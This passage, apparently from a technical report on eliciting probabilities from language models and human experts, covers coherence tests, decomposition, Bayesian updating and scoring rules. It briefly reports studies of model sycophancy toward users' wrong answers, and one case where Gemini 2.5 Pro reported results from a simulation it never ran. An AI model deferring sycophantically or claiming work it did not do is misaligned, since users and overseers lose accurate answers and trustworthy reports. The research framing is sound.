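With $\sigma = 0.04$ and no bias, one answer is typically off by 0.04 and the average of five by about 0.018. Now suppose she designed the reservoir and would like to see it full, and this adds 0.10 to every answer. One answer is then typically off by 0.108 and the average of five by 0.102. Averaging barely reduces the error, and the close agreement among her answers makes the result look more accurate than it is.

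Some biases change direction with the form of the question, and averaging the answers to opposite forms removes much of the bias. In the test by Li and colleagues, for example, Qwen tended to reject statements. This lowered its average first-token probability for "the label is X" to 0.24, while its answers about "the label is not X" implied a probability of 0.50 for X. The midpoint is 0.37, which is closer to the correct average of 0.33 than either figure.

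Asking a language model the same question in the same words and averaging its answers reduces only the randomness of sampling. Rewording the question also averages out the effects of particular phrases. Neither removes a bias that the model acquired in training and that affects its answers to every wording. With the best models, asking more than once may add little anyway. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, a single stated probability achieved over 90% of the predictive performance of a latent belief inferred from many answers.

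### The Dutch book test

The bookmaker who sold the botanist two tickets for $1.10 had made a Dutch book, a set of bets that profits whatever happens. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a Dutch book can be made against someone exactly when their probabilities are incoherent. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures a model's incoherence by treating its probabilities as prices and using a computer to find the bets with the largest guaranteed profit.

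In one of the more incoherent cases, a model estimated where a stock's next daily return would lie, measured in units of the stock's recent standard deviation, a measure of how much it usually moves.

| Event | Stated probability | Bet | Money now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return between −1 and 0 | 0.4000 | Buy a third of a $1 ticket | −$0.1333 |
| Return between 0 and 1 | 0.3833 | Buy a third of a $1 ticket | −$0.1278 |
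| Return between −1 and 1 | 0.8167 | Sell a third of a $1 ticket | +$0.2722 |

The two narrow ranges make up the wide one, so their probabilities should add up to 0.8167, but they add up to 0.7833, which is 0.0334 too low. If the return lands in either narrow range, the gambler collects a third of a dollar on that ticket and pays it out on the ticket for the wide range. If it lands elsewhere, no ticket pays. Either way, the gambler keeps the difference in ticket prices, about $0.011.

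Andrews and Sarkar cap the total stake at one unit, since otherwise the gambler could make the profit as large as he liked by betting more. The profit per unit staked is then also the smallest distance $d$ such that moving each probability by at most $d$ can make them all coherent. Here, raising the probability of each narrow range by 0.0111 and lowering that of the wide range by 0.0111 closes the gap.

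Like other coherence checks, this one doesn't require knowing the outcomes, so an analyst can use it on questions that nobody will be able to settle for decades. But the score depends on which events the analyst asks about, and adding events can raise it but never lower it.

### Fifteen models and a hundred stock-days

Andrews and Sarkar drew 100 stock-date pairs from late 2025. For each pair, they gave each model the stock's previous 60 daily returns without naming the company and divided the possible next-day returns into four ranges. These ranges can be combined into 14 events that are neither certain nor impossible, such as "below −1" or "not between 0 and 1". They asked about each event in a new conversation.

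The most coherent of the 15 models was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, with an average profit of 0.002 per unit staked. This is more than rounding could produce, but it would change few decisions. The least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2, averaged 0.199, so at least one of its answers would have to change by about 20 percentage points to make them coherent.

Accuracy varied far less, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216. The Brier score is the average squared distance from the truth, so lower is better. The range is narrow partly because nobody can predict a stock's next move very well. If the returns followed a bell curve, someone who knew nothing about the stock and read the 14 probabilities off the curve would expect to score about 0.205. Small errors also have little effect on the score, since a probability that is off by 0.1 adds only 0.01. The hundredfold spread in coherence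 therefore doesn't mean that some models understand stocks a hundred times better than others. The two measures ranked the models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.91, but coherence clearly distinguished 101 of the 105 possible pairs, against 32 for the Brier score.

About 345,000 of the study's 365,100 elicitations went to GPT-OSS-120B, because Andrews and Sarkar used it for all their experiments on the form of the question:

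| Change to the question | Effect on incoherence |
|---|---|
| State how often past returns fell in each range | Lower |
| Tell the model to count this itself and then use its judgment | Much higher |
| Name the company | Slightly higher |
| Name the company and add a news headline about it | Much higher |
| Ask about an event and its complement together | Lower |
| Ask about two loosely related events together | Higher |
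| Ask about all 14 events together | Almost none left |
| Average five repeats of each question | Slightly lower |
| Add an irrelevant remark | Usually higher, in some cases about ten times as high |

Averaging the repeats did little because 95% of the answers were identical in all five passes. GPT-OSS-120B gives steady answers to each question, but its answers to different questions are inconsistent with one another. An analyst who asked one question five times would see almost no variation and might wrongly conclude that the model had a firm and consistent view.

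The irrelevant remarks came as notes from the person requesting the forecast. Even mentioning a cup of coffee that morning or a phone battery at 70% raised incoherence. The largest increases came from a note expressing optimism and one in which the person admitted having no expertise but added "my gut says the probability is around 70%".

That last note resembles Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune, and it could make the answers incoherent. Suppose it pulls every answer a tenth of the way towards 0.7. An event at 0.30 moves to 0.34, while its complement stays at 0.70, so the two add up to 1.04. This may not be a reasoning error, because the two instances see different evidence. One reads that someone's hunch favours the event, and the other reads that it favours the complement. If each gives the hunch a little weight, both may be reasoning sensibly. This explanation would not cover a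 shift caused by mentioning coffee, which gives no evidence about the event.

Newer models may resist plain anchors better. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, gave models factual questions along with a number supposedly from a random-number generator, and scored the number's effect on their estimates from 0 (none) to 1 (the estimate moved as far as the number did). The small model Qwen3-8B scored 0.95. GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.04, and GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also scored low. However, Jhang's screening had shown that GPT-6.1 Sol could already answer many of the questions, which left little room for a random number to change its estimates. Forecasts are a harder test because the model can't recall the answers.

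Jhang also asked for five weighted estimates in a single reply. One question was whether a keen birdwatcher called Tomasz drives a lorry and belongs to a birdwatching club. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 2% when asked directly. When asked for five estimates, it gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with a weighted average of 1.9%. These estimates are not independent, because the model wrote each one with the earlier ones in its context.

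Asking for five estimates instead of one had no consistent benefit. It cut Qwen3-8B's anchoring score to 0.34 but raised GPT-OSS-120B's to 0.20. Only one of the 45 effects Jhang had planned to test was clearly large enough to matter, and it was harmful. When Jhang told GPT-OSS-120B that something had happened and then asked how likely it was, five estimates fell short of 100% by about 10 points more than a single answer did. Estimates can't exceed 100%, so any that differed from it had to be lower.

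### One conversation or many

Asking about all 14 events together removed nearly all the incoherence in GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found much the same with forecasting questions about politics, business and war. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma-4-31B and the older Qwen-2.5-32B on 30 sets of related questions, first asking each question in a separate conversation and then asking the whole set in a single conversation.

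A third of the sets paired an event with its negation, a third described one event in two ways, and a third asked about a series of thresholds. In separate conversations, nearly every model failed more than half the sets of each kind. These are some of Gemini's answers:

| Question | Answer | Related question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will China blockade or quarantine Taiwan by the deadline? | 35% | Will it not do so? | 88% |
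| Will Russia control at least 70% of Donbas? | 60% | At least 75%? | 80% |
| Will an India–Pakistan conflict cause at least 1,000 deaths? | 3% | Will the death toll reach four figures? | 10% |

When Filbry and colleagues put each set in a single conversation, Gemini failed about 10% of the sets and Gemma failed one of the 30. They conclude that the models can apply the rules of probability but have no "persistent common representation" behind answers in different conversations.

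The failure rates alone don't show that a model lacks a single credence. Filbry and colleagues count any deviation as a failure, so a pair that adds up to 101% and one that adds up to 123% both fail. A model with a single credence and a little noise in reporting it would also fail often. Better evidence comes from the size of some gaps, such as the 23 points on Taiwan, and from the finding that GPT-OSS-120B's mismatches persist when there is almost no sampling noise.

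Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) point out in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that a model may fail a test because its beliefs are incoherent or because the method of reading them is poor. They suggest using paraphrases to tell the two apart. If a reading stays the same when the wording changes but still breaks the probability rules, the beliefs are more likely at fault.

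Asking in different ways is a useful test only if the measured confidence can vary. Matta and colleagues asked a Qwen model questions that take two steps to answer, and also asked the second step alone. Getting the whole question right entails getting the second step right, so the model should never be more confident about the whole question than about the second step. Its stated probabilities broke this rule only about 5% of the time and hardly changed under paraphrase, but only because nearly all of them were close to 100%. How often the model repeated an answer over 16 runs was a better guide to whether the answer was right, and by that measure the model broke the rule 31% of the time. Paraphrasing also changed that measure by 0.16 on average. Some of this change is noise, since if a model were evenly split between two answers, two sets of 16 runs with the same wording would differ by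 about 0.14 on average.

### Finding a belief or making one

When the hydrologist reconciles two conflicting answers, the analyst hopes that she has reconsidered what she believes. An instance that sees all 14 questions about a stock can simply choose four numbers that add up to 1, one for each range, and get the other ten by addition. This would guarantee coherence even if none of the four numbers matched what the model would have answered otherwise.

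Gemini's answers on Taiwan show how the order of questions could change a model's estimates even when its answers are coherent. Suppose an instance first gives a blockade a 35% chance and is then asked for the chance of no blockade. To stay coherent, it must say 65%. If it gets the questions in the opposite order and first gives no blockade an 88% chance, it must then give a blockade 12%. Both conversations would pass the Dutch book test, but a defence ministry analyst would get an estimate of the risk nearly three times as high from the first as from the second. An analyst who asks a model related questions together should therefore do so in several new conversations, with the questions in different orders, and compare the results.

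Even so, a coherent set of credences that a model constructs carefully may be more useful for making a decision than a collection of first reactions. Andrews and Sarkar read their result as a sign that models can forecast more coherently when something makes them reason across related events, and they suggest training models to reason this way unprompted.

The effect of joint questioning depends on the task. In a classic error, people judge a woman more likely to be both a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. Jhang measured how far the probability that models gave such a combination exceeded the one they gave its less likely part. Asking for both probabilities in one reply lowered this excess by 2.3 to 3.4 percentage points in GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash, less than the 5 points Jhang had set in advance as the smallest reduction that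 would matter. There was little error to correct, since Sonnet and one of the Gemini settings already ordered the probabilities correctly on average when asked for them separately.

If the separate answers were noisy readings of one well-informed credence, reconciling them should also make them more accurate. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, using models that are now obsolete. They wrote sets of logically related questions about events in the summer of 2024, measured how badly each forecaster broke ten consistency rules, and compared this with the forecaster's Brier score. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

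| Rule | Correlation, prediction-market questions | Correlation, questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrases get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten rules combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The rule about conditional probabilities is the most informative, perhaps because no simple habit satisfies it, whereas a forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes the negation and paraphrase tests. Some of the correlation between following this rule and forecasting accurately arises because better models do better at both. But a general exam score correlated with accuracy at only 0.55 and 0.38 on the same two sets of questions, so the rule seems to provide some information about accuracy that the exam score doesn't.

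Paleka and colleagues then built a forecaster that asks a model a question along with several related ones, adjusts the answers as little as possible to make them coherent, and returns the adjusted answer to the original question. This made its forecasts more consistent on the rules it corrected for, but did not reliably make them more consistent on other rules or more accurate.

This is compatible with Joyce's proof that some coherent set of credences always beats an incoherent one, because the guaranteed gain can be tiny. For the botanist who gave 0.7 and 0.4, it was 0.005. The guarantee also covers only the total score over all the related questions, whereas a client usually wants the answer to one. If the weed arrives, correcting her 0.7 to 0.65 makes that forecast slightly worse, and only her forecast for non-arrival improves. Incoherence is a useful sign that something is wrong with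 a set of forecasts, but removing it doesn't add the missing knowledge.

### When the questioner has an opinion

If the analyst accidentally reveals an opinion, it can bias the answers to every form of the question, and averaging the answers will not remove that bias. Researchers call a model's excessive deference to its user sycophancy. According to *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), a 2025 study found that adding a line such as "I believe the answer is X" got models to agree with a wrong answer 64% of the time on average, with rates from 47% to 95% across seven families of models.

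Some deference to a user's opinion is reasonable, because the user may know something the model doesn't. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares three versions of a question: one with no opinion, one reporting that somebody expects an outcome, and one saying that "I" expect it. Suppose a model gives a negotiation a 57% chance of ending in agreement, 62% after hearing that somebody predicts agreement, and 75% after hearing that the user does. The rise from 57% to 62% may be a fair response to a stranger's view. The further 13 points have no such justification, since nothing suggests that the user knows more than the stranger.

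Atwell and colleagues also ask the model for its probability of the outcome before some piece of evidence, and how likely the evidence would be if the outcome did or didn't occur. Bayes' rule then gives the probability the model should reach given those answers. A model that starts at 0.4 and rates the evidence twice as likely if there is an agreement should end at $0.8/(0.8 + 0.6) \approx 0.57$. They found that users' opinions shifted stated probabilities more than a third party's opinion did. This usually took the answer further from Bayes' rule in models that already overreacted to evidence, but sometimes brought it closer by accident in models that underreacted.

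Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, think the common explanation of sycophancy, that models learn to please the people who rate them, puts too much weight on the user. They gave Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two GPT-5.6 models multiple-choice questions along with a claim that a wrong option was correct. The models followed the claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, and far more often still when it came from an expert or reference work. They also followed it more often when the source was described as having a better track record. Telling a model that only an independent grader would see its answer made little difference. This suggests that the models weren't trying to win approval in the moment, though training on human ratings could still have left them with a habit of agreeing.

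The model that defers least isn't necessarily the best choice, because it may also be hard to correct. When the user's suggestions were right half the time, Opus 5 adopted 21% of them and Sonnet 5 adopted 78%. When the suggestions came from a trustworthy source, Opus 5 still adopted only 27%, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Instructing models not to defer to the user had the same drawback, because it also made them less responsive to good sources.

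Shapira and colleagues counted changed answers, so their figures don't measure how far a stated probability would move. Even so, it is safest to keep the analyst's view out of the question, including hints such as "Isn't it likely that...?". If the analyst needs to include someone's opinion as evidence, they can attribute it to its real source and ask the question with and without it.

### A hundred wordings of one question

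*AutoElicit* (Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi, 2025) makes the fullest use of paraphrase, in medical statistics. A statistician who wants to predict infections from a few dozen patients can start with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what experts think before seeing the data. *AutoElicit* gets priors from language models instead. A model rewrites the general instructions ten times and the specific request ten times, which makes 100 combinations. For each one, a model estimates how strongly each measurement should count towards the prediction, such as trips to the bathroom at night, and gives its uncertainty.

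They then pooled the 100 answers without averaging them. Suppose half the wordings yield 0.2 and the other half 0.6, each give or take 0.05. Their average is 0.4, which no wording supports. Pooling keeps a peak at each value, and the overall uncertainty rises to about 0.21. The statistician can see that the answer depends on the wording, and the data can later shift weight towards one peak.

Capstick and colleagues tested the method with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a small version of DeepSeek-R1. On one artificial and five medical datasets, priors from at least one of the models beat an uninformative prior, which assumes almost nothing. The clearest case was a private dataset on urinary infections in people with dementia, which the models could not have seen in training. There the method reached a given accuracy with about 15 labelled cases, more than six months earlier in the study than the uninformative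 prior. This shows that the models' priors contained useful information. However, an uninformative prior is a weak baseline, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from using 100 wordings instead of one.

Selby and colleagues asked models to answer as an expert, a conference of experts or a layperson, with and without the SHELF protocol, and compared the answers with those of six psychologists. The roles and protocols had some effect, but the choice of model mattered more. For typical correlations in psychology, GPT-4 gave a distribution with a single central peak, while other models put most of the probability near the extremes. Neither shape closely resembled the psychologists' answers. In another test, on December weather in 25 cities, a simple statistical model often needed only two real observations to beat the language model's prior.

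Capstick and colleagues also checked the priors GPT-3.5 stated against its predictions. They gave it made-up patient records, asked it to predict the outcomes, and inferred how much weight it gave each measurement. On a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 is the maximum difference, these implied priors differed from the stated ones by 0.15 to 0.39. They were also less informative, often centred near zero, as if the measurements hardly mattered. Capstick and colleagues suspect that the model had the knowledge but failed to use it when predicting. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and newer ones may do better. But all 100 wordings had asked the model to describe the weights, so even perfect agreement among the answers would not have shown that its predictions relied on different ones.

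## Does breaking a question into parts give a better answer?

In decomposition, an analyst splits a question into parts, asks the expert for the probability of each, and computes the answer from them. This spares the expert from answering the whole question directly. It appeals most when the expert has good grounds for judging each part but no intuition about the whole.

### Three ways to split a question

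The probability of an event that takes several steps can be estimated by multiplying the probabilities of the steps, each conditional on the earlier ones having happened. Suppose the botanist is estimating how likely the weed is to establish itself in the valley. She gives 0.7 to its arriving, 0.6 to its taking root if it arrives, and 0.5 to its surviving the winter if it takes root. The overall probability is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21. If the analyst had asked her for it directly, she might have said 0.35.

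The law of total probability suits an event that depends on which of several circumstances holds. The water company wants to know whether a pumping station will open on time, which depends on whether a permit arrives by March. An engineer gives 0.4 to the permit arriving, 0.7 to an on-time opening if it does, and 0.2 to one if it doesn't:

$$0.7 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.40.$$

His direct answer is 0.55.

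Bayes' rule suits questions on which evidence arrives piece by piece. Suppose 5% of gates like the dam's have a hidden crack, and an ultrasound test gives a warning for 80% of cracked gates and 10% of sound ones. The odds of a crack start at 1 to 19. A warning multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, 0.8/0.1 = 8, which gives odds of 8 to 19, or a probability of 0.30. Someone who considers only the 80% detection rate might say 0.7. If a diver then reports a noise that is three times as likely from a cracked gate as from a sound one, the odds rise to 24 to 19, or a probability of 0.56. The second multiplication is valid only if the diver's report is independent of the test, given the true state of the gate. If the diver had already heard about the warning, the report may just repeat it.

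In *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026), an AI agent forecasts in this form, giving a base probability and one multiplier for each factor, so that a reader can check what each contributed. Another version of Bayes' rule divides by the overall probability of the evidence. Asking the model for that number separately is risky because the result can exceed 1. For example, a prior of 0.6, a likelihood of 0.9 and an overall probability of 0.5 would give 1.08. Atwell and colleagues instead computed the overall probability from the other parts.

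### How errors spread

If three factors in a chain are each 10% too high, the product is 33% too high, because $1.1^3 \approx 1.33$. If the errors are independent and each factor is typically off by 10% in either direction, the errors partly cancel and the product is typically off by about 17%. With ten factors, the product is 159% too high if every factor is 10% too high, but typically off by about 32% if the errors are independent.

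The same thing happens with likelihood ratios. Suppose five independent pieces of evidence each favour an event by 1.5 to 1, and an expert reads each as favouring it by 2 to 1. Starting from 10%, she should end at 46% but ends at 78%.

Errors do less damage with the law of total probability because it takes a weighted average. Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988), in *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, treated each stated probability as a credence plus random error and worked out when decomposition would reduce the noise. If all the engineer's probabilities are typically off by 0.1, his computed answer is typically off by about 0.09, which is barely better than answering directly. If the permit hardly mattered, the error would be 0.07. If it mattered a great deal, with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 in place of 0.7 and 0.2, the error would be 0.12,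 and he would do better to answer directly. So splitting the question reduces noise most when the permit is least relevant. A better reason to split it is to make sure he considers the permit.

When the experts are people, the analyst can send each part to whoever knows most about it, such as a planning lawyer for the permit and an engineer for the building work. Their errors are then less likely to have a common cause. A single model answers every part with the same weights, even if the analyst opens a new conversation for each, so its errors can share a cause. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, found that their models' forecasts were too high on average. On roughly 1,500 questions about late 2025, the models' average forecasts were between 0.37 and 0.42, but only 29% of the events happened. If this bias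 raised each of three probabilities by the same ratio, their product would be two to three times too high. Using different models for the parts would help only to the extent that their biases differ.

### When decomposition helps people

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, asked people to estimate quantities such as how much Polaroid film Americans used in a year. Some answered directly, while others estimated the parts of a calculation. The decomposed estimates were more accurate, especially on questions people knew little about. MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1988), in *Structuring Knowledge Retrieval*, compared aids that ranged from very loose guidance to full instructions for the calculation, and found that people did better with more structure.

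MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, found that breaking a question into parts helped with quantities that were extreme and very uncertain, but often made other estimates worse. A guess about film sales can be wrong by a factor of a thousand, which leaves a lot of room for improvement, but a probability of 0.4 can't be more than 0.6 from the truth. The studies of quantities are therefore a better guide to estimating the chance of a one-in-a-million accident than the chance that a pumping station will open on time.

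Splitting a question can also change the answer by bringing neglected cases to mind. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, asked students about the causes of death of a random American. Those who judged "natural causes" gave an average of 58%. Those who judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately gave 22%, 18% and 33%, a total of 73%. The estimate for unnatural causes also rose, from 32% to 53%, when the question named accidents and homicide. More than 90% of deaths are natural, so naming the cases made the estimate for natural causes more accurate but the estimate for unnatural causes less so.

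An analyst can unintentionally push an answer up or down by the way they split the question. Listing more ways for a dam to fail tends to raise the total probability of failure, and listing more steps that must all go right tends to lower the product of their probabilities.

The probabilities models give to named cases often fail to add up correctly too. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) gave a GPT-5.1 forecaster access to news searches and had it judge the probability of each outcome separately, in sets where exactly one outcome had to happen. The totals typically differed from 1 by nearly 0.5. The paper reports the size of these errors but not whether the totals were usually too high, as support theory would predict for people.

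### Eighty networks

The simplest repair is to divide each answer by the total, so that the answers sum to one. *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization* (Nafar, Venable and colleagues, 2025) used this method in the largest test of whether models can supply the parts. A Bayesian network consists of a diagram, whose arrows show which quantities depend directly on which others, and a table of conditional probabilities for each quantity. The researchers took 80 published networks from fields such as medicine and engineering, kept the arrows, and asked models to fill in the tables. A typical question was how likely lung cancer is in a person who smokes.

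GPT-4o, the best of the models, produced distributions closer to the published ones than treating every possibility as equally likely did. When the names of the quantities were replaced with random ones, it did little better than a random number generator, so it was using the meaning of the questions. Asking about each possible value separately and rescaling the answers worked better than asking for the whole distribution at once, while using token probabilities did worse than random numbers.

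An analyst without GPT-4o would have needed at least 30 data points from a typical network to match its estimates. Combining those estimates with as few as three data points did better than GPT-4o alone or 30 data points alone. GPT-4o is now old, and current models may do better.

The published tables are an imperfect standard, however. The networks came from a collection that includes some with probabilities that experts supplied or researchers made up, and matching those shows agreement rather than accuracy. Models may also have seen the original papers in training. Nafar and colleagues didn't compare answers computed from a network with direct answers to the same questions, so their results show that models can provide useful parts, but not that combining the parts gives better answers than asking directly.

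### Forecasts from parts

Bosse and colleagues compared forecasts made with and without subquestions. For 500 of their questions, an AI agent wrote three to five informative subquestions. GPT-5 researched and forecast each one, and Gemini 3 Pro then answered the main question given all of this material. With the subquestions, its Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132, and it scored better than without them in 94% of random resamplings of the data.

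All the improvement came from better calibration. With subquestions, Gemini was slightly worse at separating events that happened from those that didn't. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the subquestions, because they came with extra research done two days later. Gemini chose the final figure by judgment instead of calculating it from the parts, so the result is stronger evidence for thinking about the parts than for doing arithmetic with them.

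*LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test of the arithmetic by comparing two methods that use the same evidence. The direct forecaster reads all the evidence in one prompt and answers. The other method, also called LEAP, shows a model one piece of evidence at a time and asks only how strongly it supports each possible answer. For most questions, the model replies in words, which software turns into likelihoods. The software then keeps one item from each group that shares a source and combines the result with a prior by Bayes' rule.

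Across five models, LEAP always improved accuracy. It improved the Brier score clearly for two models and modestly for one, and made almost no difference for the other two. On a smaller set of questions, the researchers removed pieces of the method to see which mattered:

| Method | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Direct forecast | 0.269 | 0.184 |
| Average of two direct forecasts, given LEAP's prior | 0.250 | 0.147 |
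| LEAP without the prior | 0.281 | 0.213 |
| LEAP without grouping evidence by source | 0.230 | 0.158 |
| Full LEAP | 0.206 | 0.088 |

Giving the direct forecaster the same prior as LEAP and a similar amount of computation closed about 30% of the gap in Brier score, so most of LEAP's gain came from how it uses the evidence. Without a prior, LEAP did worse than asking directly. The calibration error also nearly doubled when several reports of the same story counted as separate evidence.

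Combining the parts well is a separate skill. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), a paper on predicting from training data whether a model will misbehave, found that a forecaster that breaks the question into parts beat 17 leading models. However, the forecaster had been trained on the same benchmark, so the comparison was uneven. A more useful test gave GPT-5.6 Sol the forecaster's four input signals without its trained method of combining them. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked cases almost as well as the forecaster, but its probabilities were far worse calibrated.

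### Do models follow Bayes' rule?

An instance that updates its own probabilities correctly should reach the same answer as an analyst who applies Bayes' rule to the parts. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) used token probabilities to test whether models that had only learned to predict text update correctly. For instance, they measured how likely a model was to name Shakespeare or Jane Austen as a speaker's favourite author, before and after the speaker mentioned liking "social observers". They then compared the change in odds with the change implied by the model's own likelihoods.

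The correlation between the two changes ranged from about 0.48 to 0.74 and was higher in larger models. But every model updated too little. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, evidence that should have multiplied the odds by 8 typically multiplied them by about 2.6. Random error in the measured likelihoods may explain part of the shortfall, since it would make any model look less responsive than it is. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about today's best models.

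Other tests found that models gave evidence too much weight. In an example from *AutoDiscovery* (2025), a model with a strong prior belief in a hypothesis gave it a probability of 0.51 after seeing weak evidence, as if it had no prior. Combining the prior and the evidence by formula gave 0.74. Gupta, Corona and colleagues found in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* that coin flips shown in the prompt outweighed an explicit statement of the coin's bias, but that models otherwise broadly updated as Bayes' rule requires, with most of the error coming from bad priors.

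Models that reason can handle the arithmetic. Filbry and colleagues invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six laboratory tests, and put all the relevant probabilities in the prompt. Without reasoning, models ended up assigning the right protein a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian did. With reasoning, the newer models came close to the exact answer. In a harder version, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified the need for a computer simulation but reported results from one it hadn't run. Once it could run code, it came close to the right answer. Long interactions may still be a problem, since *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models' updates became less Bayesian as games went on.

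A model can also pass such a test without reasoning carefully. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), GPT-4o and Claude roughly matched the answers that Bayes' rule gave from their own priors and likelihoods. But over 95% of their likelihood ratios were infinite, because the models had called the evidence impossible under one of the two hypotheses. Bayes' rule then gives an answer of 100% whatever the prior, so a model passes if it answers close to 100%.

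A model can also follow Bayes' rule and still forecast badly. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) tested several ways for models to take in evidence and measured how far each departed from a Bayesian update. Some were nearly Bayesian, while others seemed to follow a learned shortcut. The shortcuts often did better on the tasks the probabilities were meant to serve. The researchers take this as a sign that the models' own probabilities describe the world wrongly, in which case applying Bayes' rule exactly carries those errors in full into the forecast. The expert who read five weak clues as strong ones would have been closer to the right answer of 46% if she had updated less than Bayes' rule required.

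Training can bring a model closer to ideal updating. In a task devised by Qiu and colleagues, a model watches a user choose flights over five rounds and then recommends the next one. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of a small Gemma model on this task. The version trained on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian agreed with that Bayesian 84% of the time, against 69% for the version trained on what users actually chose. Guessing would give 33%. Even when the ideal Bayesian is wrong about the user, its recommendation is reasonable given the evidence so far, whereas the user's actual choice may depend on preferences not yet revealed. The measure favours the version trained to copy the Bayesian, and one task with flights can't show that the improvement extends to questions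 about dams or elections.

*Position* (2026), a paper on systems of AI agents, recommends doing the Bayesian calculation in software outside the model. This removes arithmetic errors but can't correct inaccurate inputs.

### When the parts and the whole disagree

The engineer's direct answer was 55%, but his answers to the parts implied 40%. Before choosing one or averaging them, the analyst can work out what would have to change for the two to agree. If his other figures stay the same, the permit would need a 70% chance of arriving instead of 40%, or the station would need a 45% chance of opening on time without it instead of 20%. Changing only the chance of opening on time with the permit can't close the gap, because it would have to be above 100%. The analyst can then ask the engineer whether either of the first two figures is too low. The engineer may know, for example, that the company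 can start work under a temporary permit, and have overlooked this when he answered 20%.

The same approach makes sense with a model, although a model may change its answers too readily when someone points out a conflict. Yuan and colleagues compared several ways to resolve conflicts between related forecasts from their GPT-5.1 forecaster. The forecasts concerned events and their complements, sets of exclusive outcomes, and events that imply one another, so the results may not apply to chains or Bayesian updates.

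| Method | Change in Brier score (negative is better) |
|---|---|
| Move the forecasts to a consistent set | −2.8% |
| Average ten runs of each question | −6.6% |
| Have an untrained model reconcile them | +4.0% |
| Have a trained model reconcile them after reading the reasoning | −9.3% |

The untrained model made the forecasts perfectly consistent but less accurate. The trained model improved accuracy the most, though it left some inconsistency, and its gain fell to 2.7% without the forecaster's written reasoning. It is rarely clear from the conflicting numbers alone which one is wrong, but a reader of the reasoning may see that one forecast missed a piece of news. An analyst without a trained reconciler can still read the reasoning behind both answers, and averaging repeated runs is a good fallback.

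The more accurate answer is not necessarily the one the model believes. If the engineer were a model, no instance would have stated 0.40, because the analyst would have computed it from answers that might come from three conversations. People can believe things they have never worked out, such as that 1,012 is even, but only if they would agree at once. An instance that saw the product of its three answers might instead retract one of them. The link between the computed answer and the model's beliefs is even weaker with LEAP, because software assigns the numbers to the model's words.

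A reasoning model may split the question up itself before it gives a direct answer, so the direct answer isn't clearly purer than the one built from parts. In that case, the analyst is comparing two decompositions. A conflict between the answers also doesn't show that one of them is insincere. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) points out that a decision maker can "truthfully" hold inconsistent beliefs.

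How the model uses the numbers may be better evidence of its credence. Suppose it must advise the company whether to hire temporary pumps, which is worth the money only if the station has less than a 50% chance of opening on time. If the model consistently advises against hiring them, a credence of 0.55 explains its advice better than one of 0.40, even if 0.40 turns out to be the better forecast.

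## Can a model be given a reason to report what it believes?

An engineer who is 70% sure that a pumping station will open on time may tell his client that he is 90% sure. Analysts who pay for forecasts can discourage such exaggeration by using a proper scoring rule, which gives the engineer his best expected score when he states his actual credence. Whether the same rule can make a language model honest depends on how a score affects the model.

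### Why honesty gets the best score

The Brier score charges the engineer the squared distance between his report and the outcome. If his credence is $p$ and he reports $q$, he expects to lose

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2.$$

His report affects only the second term, which is zero when $q = p$ and positive otherwise. The logarithmic score charges him $-\ln q$ if the station opens on time and $-\ln(1-q)$ if it doesn't. He again does best at $q = p$, but there is no limit to what he can lose by being wrongly certain. With a credence of 0.7, he expects these losses:

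| Report | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 0.29 | 1.39 |
| 1 | 0.30 | Infinite |

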